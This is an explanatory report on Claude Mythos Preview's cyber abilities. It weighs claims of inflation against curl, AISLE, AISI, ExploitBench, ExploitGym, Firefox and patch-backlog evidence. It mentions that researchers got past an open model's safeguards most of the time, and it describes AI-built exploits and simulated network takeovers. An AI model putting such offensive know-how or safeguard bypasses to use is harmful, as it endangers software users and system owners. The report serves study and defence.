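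If Anthropic's assessment is right, wide availability came after four months, sooner than the six to twelve it had forecast. If the gap is the six to seven months that Barry measured, a downloadable model equal to Mythos Preview was due in October or November, around the start of the forecast range. Either way, defenders had a head start of only about half a year.

This outcome supports the officials' view that no company would keep such abilities to itself, but it weakens the case for their optimism. The spread of these abilities frees the Pentagon from depending on one supplier, but it also equips attackers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai responds that open-source developers and small security teams also need these tools and should not have to depend on a few closed providers. That is a fair point, since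 Glasswing reached only about 200 organizations.

### How far this view differs from the turning-point claim

Sutton and Michael disagreed with Lyons less than their cheerful tone suggests. Michael also thought AI had crossed a threshold, and called it a "national security moment". Lyons spoke of models like Mythos, not of Mythos alone. Sutton and Michael's main disagreement is with people who treat this one model as the turning point. Michael thought Mythos was simply the first of a series when it appeared in April 2026, and that if Anthropic had never built it, a rival would have forced the same decisions on the government a few months later. OpenAI's results by July make that likely.

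Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, arguing that freely available models are already so useful to attackers that organizations must prepare whatever happens to Mythos. That is good advice, but the article doesn't account for how the first developer's release decision affects everyone else. Anthropic chose to give defenders the first months with Mythos Preview, whereas a company that had published the weights in April would have given attackers access during those months too.

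Michael soon began to treat individual releases as important. On June 4 he said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing, and gave Mythos as an example, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He also backed a plan for companies to give the government 30 days to examine models with such abilities.

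## The view that the claims about Mythos were inflated

Sutton and Michael expected rivals to match Mythos Preview soon. Some security experts thought other models already matched it, at least at finding flaws, and that Anthropic's publicity had obscured this. In a June 8 blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and prominent security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the program "a fantastic PR move". He said it had persuaded people that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which was "just not true". He also thought there was "something fishy" about the data, because Anthropic reported many flaws and almost no patches and refused to release the details.

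Schneier had already called the announcement a publicity exercise in April, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, but he accepted that the new models could write working exploits without human help. He said the people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could date it exactly, but he objected to treating one company's model as its source.

On May 13, Schneier (2026) cited apparently strong evidence in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. AISI had found the two models comparable, even though anyone could already use OpenAI's. But AISI mostly tests models on breaking into systems, which is a poor measure of how well they search source code. Epoch AI also points out that some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. The better evidence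 about finding flaws comes from curl and the company AISLE.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, signed up for access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. He never received it. Instead, someone who had the model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on May 6.

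The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counted all four as false alarms. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not classed as security flaws, and nearly all of them were real.

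Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that Mythos found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. Three of those tools, from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including those for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other code. He also thought that Mythos, like many of its competitors, would probably find a huge number of flaws in any project that had never used such tools.

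Curl turned out to have many flaws left, contrary to the obvious defense of Mythos. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May he was working through more than one security report a day and had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. That release, in June, fixed a record 18. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, four were medium severity and 14 low, and one dated from 2001. In the autumn, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* and called one "rather significant".

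AISLE says it found six of the 18 June flaws, including the oldest, which involved the way curl reuses connections. The Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered, so the model had apparently examined that area and missed a flaw that someone else found within weeks.

However, this compares one scan with the work of a crowd of researchers, many of whom came to curl because of Stenberg's post. A closer comparison is with an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer found 22 issues, and when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported on the work, his team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. One search with any one company's model seems to find only a little in code like this. The curl result is good evidence against the idea that Mythos finds nearly everything.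 It is weaker evidence of how Mythos compares with other models, because nobody tested them with the same code, instructions and budget.

### AISLE's small models

AISLE sells a system that uses AI models to find and fix software flaws. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested small, cheap models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One flaw was in the FreeBSD operating system's code for sharing files over a network. The code copied data sent by a stranger into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit, which could let an attacker take over the machine. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models found this flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was harder. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem, and another classified the code as sound.

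But Fort had isolated the faulty function before giving it to the models, sometimes with a hint about what to consider. He says the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do when searching a whole codebase. Such a search also requires models to avoid flagging sound code, which they did badly. When a reader gave one of them the repaired FreeBSD function, it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code every time, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs, a result that a commenter in the online forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* called terrible. At that rate, 10,000 sound functions would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. Ordinary code should trigger false alarms less often than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but even a much lower rate would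 overwhelm the people who have to check them.

AISLE's next experiment largely answered this objection. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that gave all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. For each file, the model first identified where untrusted data came in, then looked for flaws, and then rechecked its findings several times to remove mistakes. It found the showcase flaw in two out of three runs and never reported it in the repaired version of the file.

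The full scan took ten hours and turned up hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that the program ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed that one was a real bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. Using the models cost less than $100 for the whole weekend, not counting the experts' time.

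Fort admits that this method would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE has found with its full system. It may also be unreliable. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent tester, clearbluejar, ran AISLE's program with two downloadable models. Both at first seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw, though a second run complicated that result. Stronger support came in August from the security researcher Niels Provos, whose work is described in Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*. Provos built a workflow in which one AI agent decides which specialist agent to send next and keeps a log of what they have tried. According to APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the workflow reproduced some of the published finds and discovered new zero-days, using two older Claude models and a downloadable Chinese one. The new discoveries are stronger evidence than the reproductions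 because nobody knew beforehand that there was anything to find.

Publicly available models could therefore find many real flaws. Anthropic conceded this on May 22, but said those models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at exploiting the ones they find.

AISLE says much less about exploits. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos Preview needed to deliver more than 1,000 bytes through a gap that let in about 300, so it split the attack across 15 separate requests. None of Fort's models proposed this when he described the problem to them. Several proposed other workarounds, which nobody tested. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks, which tests of flaw-finding don't measure.

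Fort made a bolder claim in June, arguing in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company matched Mythos at finding zero-days and sometimes beat it. He counted the flaws that software projects had publicly credited AISLE and Anthropic with finding. FreeBSD had credited each with three. In its April release, OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, credited AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. The credits are genuine, but they are a poor measure of what Mythos can find, because thousands of Anthropic's findings had not yet been checked.

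Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The code was largely the same, and the older model went first, when there were easier bugs to find. But Mozilla may also have searched much harder the second time, which is why Epoch AI thought the gain in finding flaws was unclear, though it was sure of a jump in exploit development. One of Schneier's readers objected that, without the data he complained was missing, he could not know that Mythos was no better. The criticism is fair, because Schneier had good reason to doubt Anthropic's lead in finding flaws but not enough to deny it.

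### Who gains from the claims

Anthropic relied on outside investors and later filed to go public. Another of Schneier's readers thought Project Glasswing came suspiciously close to the share sale. Describing a model as too dangerous to release is also good advertising for it. Rubrik and Qualys, which hosted the officials in May, sell products that look more necessary when the threat looks worse. AISLE benefits from the opposite message, that customers can do without Mythos if they have a good system around an ordinary model. Fort concedes that his June article might sound like "a founder hyping his own company".

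A company with money at stake might well make the same claim whether or not it was true, so its word alone should not persuade anyone. A test is good evidence if it would have come out differently had the claim been false. FreeBSD's developers had no reason to accept a false report, and they patched the flaw Mythos Preview found. OpenSSL's developers also accepted AISLE's reports, so those flaws were real regardless of what either company hoped to gain. Stenberg's account is especially credible because his own team checked the findings and he was not selling a rival scanner.

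A company's motives still matter when it chooses which results to publish. If it leaves out the failures, the overall impression can be misleading even when every example is true.

### What Anthropic withheld

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay written with David Lie, Schneier (2026) mainly complained that the claims about Mythos were inflated. They called Anthropic's examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. The published figures on the 198 reports checked by contractors did not give this rate, because they measured how serious the flaws were. Schneier and Lie also suspected that Mythos would do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the code in medical devices. They wanted independent audits, overall performance figures and funded access for academics. They said they were not condemning Anthropic, and they took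 its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness.

Anthropic answered in its May 22 update that publishing details before patches were widely installed would put users at risk. The convention is to wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch. In the meantime, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in open-source software and found that 90.6% were real. These totals, published more than two weeks before Schneier wrote his June post, partly answer it.

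The same update weakened Anthropic's April claim that the contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Only 62.4% of those 1,752 flaws turned out to be high or critical, so the earlier sample seems to have made the model's ratings look more accurate than they were.

Anthropic also published a ledger of hashes, which it had first used in April. Each hash is a cryptographic fingerprint of a report's full text, and changing even one word of the report would change the hash. AISLE published a hash for its 26-year-old FreeBSD bug, so Anthropic was not alone in withholding details.

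Schneier did have grounds for impatience. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger showed just 27 fixed flaws and that Anthropic had added nothing in nearly three weeks. Ten findings were past Anthropic's own 90-day limit, and the showcase FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger.

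After Anthropic's large update in late August, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, still counted only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, against 421 on Anthropic's own dashboard. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. Garrity also questioned what share of the flaws were real, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weaker because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

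By November 2 there was much more to check. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and named many of the flaws, including the FreeBSD one, though only 629 had patches. Outside firms had judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. This makes it very hard to argue that Anthropic had invented the flaws or that most were false alarms. The percentage is somewhat too high, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Schneier and Lie had asked for the false-alarm rate in the model's raw output, but it remained unknown because the firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 findings.

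These figures also combine Mythos with other Claude models and omit the cost of each search. They can't show whether Mythos is better at finding flaws, the point on which Schneier was most certain. Anthropic could help settle that question by running an older model on the same code with the same budget and publishing both sets of results.

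## Whether Mythos was a jump in ability

Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits is much easier to judge than its skill at finding flaws. By the end of May 2026, AISI and two university-led groups had tested it and competing models on the same hard tasks, most of which involved breaking into something. There was no equally demanding public test of searching source code for flaws.

### AISI's simulated attacks

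Anthropic ran many of the trials of Mythos Preview, but AISI also ran its own. AISI's simpler trials are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports a 73% success rate on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI called this continued improvement, and saw a more significant advance in attacks with many steps.

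To test those, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", in which the goal is to attack industrial equipment. It got stuck among the office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

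AISI then received a later snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in none.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so 6 against 3 is weak evidence by itself. The results on Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation. The ranges are also a poor test of discovering new weaknesses, because AISI planted the ones in them. Nobody defended these networks during the tests.

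### Tasks that take an expert all day

AISI also uses its shorter exercises to track progress over time. It defines an exercise's length as the time a human expert needs to finish it. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

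In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizons of the best models were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

The February figure looks fairly solid, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that these capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Progress was therefore already very fast before April, and a model had to be very good to stand out.

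It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview beat the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A model's horizon is the task length beyond which it fails more than a fifth of the time. These two models hardly failed, so their horizons could be around 12 hours or far longer. AISI keeps the low token limit because without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. It could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

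### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separate the skills by giving the model a known flaw and asking only for the exploit.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They gave each model the patch, so it did not have to search for the flaw, and they left V8's normal defenses on. Software checked for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and one action.

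In the main test, Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the eight publicly available models reached it on any. In a second version, which prompts a model to keep going or to wrap up, Mythos Preview reached it on 16. Cheng and colleagues credit it with 21, the number of flaws on which it succeeded in at least one version. Lee and Brumley did get GPT-5.5 to full code execution on one flaw by running it inside OpenAI's own programming tool.

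Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Software scored the attempts, which left little room for generous marking. The difference in cost is a better reason to be cautious about the comparison. An attempt cost about $204 on average for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 could have made four times as many attempts for the same money. More attempts probably would not have closed the gap, since many of the public models' attempts stalled with plenty of turns left.

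The gap between 18 and zero exaggerates the difference in skill because it counts only complete exploits, which can make a fairly steady rise in skill look sudden. Mythos Preview built the basic tools of an attack inside V8 for 35 flaws, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 16 and GPT-5.5 for 13. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) quotes scores that give credit for every step, on which Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 57.2 to 40.7. But an attacker usually needs a complete exploit, so the danger may have risen more sharply than skill.

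*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of software, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel (core) of Linux. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that only unauthorized code could reach, and an AI judge must agree that it used the intended flaw. In the main test, with standard defenses off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Some of the 898 flaws cannot be exploited in this way. Epoch AI assumes that about 65% can, and counting only those would raise Mythos Preview's success rate from 17% to 27%.

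Mythos's advance on the best earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was about threefold. GPT-5.4, which AISI had already tested by April, solved 54. Anthropic's comparison makes the advance look tenfold because it uses Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also ran the ExploitGym trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Claude alone judged those trials, while a Claude model and an OpenAI model both judged the others and people settled the disagreements. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of 58 exploits. None of this could explain a lead of 157 to 15, but it makes a lead of 157 to 120 less certain.

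The size of the lead depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Another Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full code execution, main test (of 41 flaws) | 18 | 0 | 0 (Opus 4.7) |
| ExploitBench: credit for every step (out of 100) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 (Opus 4.8) |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw (of 898) | 157 | 120 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitGym: exploits using any flaw | 226 | 210 | 36 (Opus 4.6) |
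| ExploitGym: repeat successes with standard defenses on | 45 | 21 | 0 (Opus 4.6) |

Models often broke in through another flaw instead of the intended one. If those cases count, GPT-5.5 nearly matches Mythos Preview, and it was ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. But apart from the ExploitBench result, Mythos Preview's lead is widest with the defenses on, the conditions closest to a real attack. With six hours per flaw instead of two, Mythos Preview also kept producing new exploits, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

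### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. It plotted models' scores against their release dates and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. On that trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's score around November 2026, about seven months later than they did, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

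Much of the evidence for the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, an Anthropic test in which models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials in all of these except AISI's. The best reason to believe in the jump is that AISI's results also support it.

Anthropic's latest smart-contract results look less like a jump. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. But Cheng and colleagues treat it as part of a trend among Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, in which the simulated money taken doubled every 0.7 months. Twelve contracts are too few to outweigh the other tests, but the result shows how much the finding of a jump depends on the earlier trend used for comparison.

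Even so, many people thought in early May that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. AISI had reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview, and did better on some capture-the-flag exercises. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) said this meant the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two models as on par.

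Those reports were right about the version AISI had tested, the early checkpoint that Epoch AI places very close to GPT-5.5. AISI's May results are for the much stronger version that Glasswing members received.

Many of the tests had also become too easy. CyberGym, for example, measures whether models can trigger 1,507 known flaws. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so even a perfect model would be unlikely to score much above 95%, and it suspects that the best models have effectively reached the maximum. Near the top of such a scale, a large difference in skill may hardly affect the score. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were hard enough to separate the models, appeared only in May. By July the problem was widespread. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, an annual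 review of the field, on tests meant to stay hard for years that lasted only months.

In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol far above the old trend line, as Mythos Preview had been. Since models from two companies beat the trend by a wide margin within a few months, it is most likely that the trend has become steeper and that Mythos Preview was the first clear sign of the change.

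### Counting flaws in Firefox

The most striking evidence of Mythos's ability to find flaws is still the 271 vulnerabilities it found in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check whether an attacker could use a flaw. It rates a flaw as high severity if the flaw causes certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that someone could exploit it with enough effort. The 271 vulnerabilities therefore provide very little evidence about Mythos's ability to develop exploits.

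Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025. The number rose to 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and then to 423 in April. Mythos Preview did not find all of the bugs fixed in April. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found several dozen more with other models or with older methods such as fuzzing.

Mozilla attributes the increase to better models and much better ways of using them. In February it received a first set of flaws that Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6, and it fixed 22 of them in Firefox 148. It then built its own harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and lets it run code to test its guesses. Mozilla tried the harness with Opus 4.6, which found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws, and then ran many copies at once, each searching a different file. It switched to Mythos Preview only after that. So the model, the harness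 and the amount of computing all changed between the 22 flaws and the 271.

Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that it used an "early version" of Mythos Preview. The final version might have found more. Mozilla also reports that a better model improves every part of the process, including the test cases that prove a bug is real. The switch to Mythos probably made some difference, but the totals don't measure how much.

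Suppose an old model and a new one each find one real flaw for every $1,000 of computing. A company that spends $20,000 on the old model and later $250,000 on the new one will report 20 flaws and then 250, even though the new model is no better.

In a real search, the easy flaws are found first, so each further $1,000 usually yields fewer. If spending rose tenfold and the number of flaws also rose tenfold, the new model would therefore probably be better. But Mozilla has not published the spending on either search, so that conclusion can't be drawn. A fair test would give both models the same version of the code, the same harness and the same budget.

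Tests that give models "the same budget" define it differently. ExploitBench gives each model the same number of turns, AISI the same number of tokens, and ExploitGym the same number of hours. None of them equalizes spending, and Mythos Preview was expensive. A security team with a fixed sum to spend might find more flaws by running a cheaper model many times, even if the expensive one is better on each run.

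### The rise in published flaws

The same problem affects the figures for the whole industry. Software companies and outside researchers record known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, whose entries are called CVEs. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI found that the total kept climbing, to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The July figure was roughly five times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement.

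This large increase began when Mythos Preview arrived, but so did a great deal of spending, through Glasswing's free credits and OpenAI's Daybreak program. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the searches, and that interest in finding bugs also grew. The June and July figures also reflect newer models.

Mosk tried to separate the effect of access from other changes in those months. He compared 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access published more than twice as many vulnerabilities as he estimated they would have without it, and about 150% more of the high-impact ones. Their disclosures had nearly doubled in March, when the first partners were already using the model but the public had not yet heard of it, so general excitement about Mythos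 can't explain that early rise.

The study makes it hard to believe that Project Glasswing had no effect, but firms with access to the model also got free credits and a reason to search hard. Mosk's comparison can't separate the effects of those from the model's skill. The Chinese firms had weaker models of their own and different disclosure rules. Mosk also compared the American firms with other large non-Chinese firms, but he had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined the program in June.

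### Searches on more equal terms

A few researchers have compared models under the same conditions, mostly on flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested models on six of these flaws, including the ones in OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Each model got the right file, three attempts per flaw and strict limits on time and tokens. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. None of them found the OpenBSD flaw. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, a much older model, so the result doesn't show what Anthropic's public models could do in 2026.

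*Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reports a similar result. Semgrep gave each of five models eight attempts at the file with the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time, and the best of the others came close once. These results suggest that Mythos Preview's discoveries were hard for other models, at least with simple instructions and few attempts.

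A better harness can change that. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system that makes a model write down what the code is supposed to guarantee and then look for places where the code breaks those guarantees. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had already reported. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39. One success is not enough to tell how often the method fails.

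Tests on flaws that Mythos Preview discovered are also biased in its favor. People know about these flaws because it found them, and tests on flaws that GPT-5.5 had found first would make GPT-5.5 look better. None of the three tests measured how often Mythos Preview would succeed under the same limits.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) avoided the bias by searching for unpublished flaws. They ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each on the same production code, with the same search method, and recorded the cost of each confirmed flaw. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most, 121 per run at 87 cents each. GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25 each, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 49.5, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Being good at attacks evidently does not make a model equally good at finding flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was strong in simulated attacks,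 found 95, while GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 at about an eighth of the cost per flaw.

The study did not include any Mythos model. It also used code for a web service, whose typical flaws differ from the memory errors that Mythos Preview found in operating systems and browsers. Still, it is the best evidence so far that the most expensive models don't necessarily find the most flaws. Even GLM-5.3 found only 60% of the 265 flaws the models found in total, so a company that switches models will find something new even if the second model is no better than the first. This may explain some of what Mythos Preview found in its first weeks.

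The closest thing to a direct comparison that includes Mythos Preview is an unpublished Anthropic test on open-source programs. According to Epoch AI, the model has to find a flaw and take it as far as it can towards an exploit, and causing a crash counts as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. That is a solid improvement, but much smaller than the gap in complete exploits.

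Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. The claim about seriousness is doubtful, since outside reviewers often rated the flaws as less serious than the model had. The claim about false alarms is more plausible, because a model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed how few false alarms there were. Fewer false alarms may help the people who check the reports more than a longer list of flaws would.

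## Whether flaws can be fixed faster than they are exploited

A flaw that Mythos Preview finds stays dangerous until someone installs a patch for it, and most of the work comes after the discovery. Someone has to verify that the flaw is real, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and release a patch. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker only has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it.

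AI has sped up finding flaws more than any later step. A model can also help verify a flaw by building a test case that triggers it, and it can draft the report and suggest a patch. But a maintainer still has to judge whether the patch breaks something else. AI does the least to speed up installing patches.

One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reports that the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so convincingly imitate a bank's site. The library now has a patch, but each device maker has to build the new version into its own software before customers can install the fix.

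Releasing a patch also puts everyone who has not yet installed it at greater risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to publicly known flaws, which security researchers call N-days, that owners have patched on only some of their devices.

### Where the flaws piled up

In Anthropic's scans of open-source software, review has lagged behind detection. By May 22 the company had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed that 1,094 of these were high or critical.

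Anthropic projected that the scans had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 reports they checked, or 62.4%, and applying that rate to all 6,202 reports gives about 3,870. The projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports were as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones, which may be optimistic if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

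As of May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a review, and 175 of the flaws sent this way were serious only by the model's own rating, so the 530 are not all among the 1,094. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them, more than it had reported so far.

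Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. Excluding the serious flaws, they had patched 22 of 1,066, about 2%. They seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first. Most reports of the lesser flaws had also had no human review, which may have discouraged maintainers from acting on them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many of the reports were still within the 90 days it allows for a repair. Its count probably missed some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers also had too much to do. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, they were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from elsewhere, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

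If the 90-day window was the main cause of the backlog, most of the flaws reported by May should have had patches by late August. If the main cause was overloaded maintainers, the backlog should have kept growing.

### The backlog by November

The backlog roughly tripled. Anthropic's dashboard for November 2 gives these totals, which include flaws found by other Claude models:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
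|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, which is progress. (November's 12% isn't comparable with May's 14%, which covers only serious flaws.) But over those five months maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while the total reported to them grew by about 21 a day. The actual rate of new reports was probably higher, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the total before the November update.

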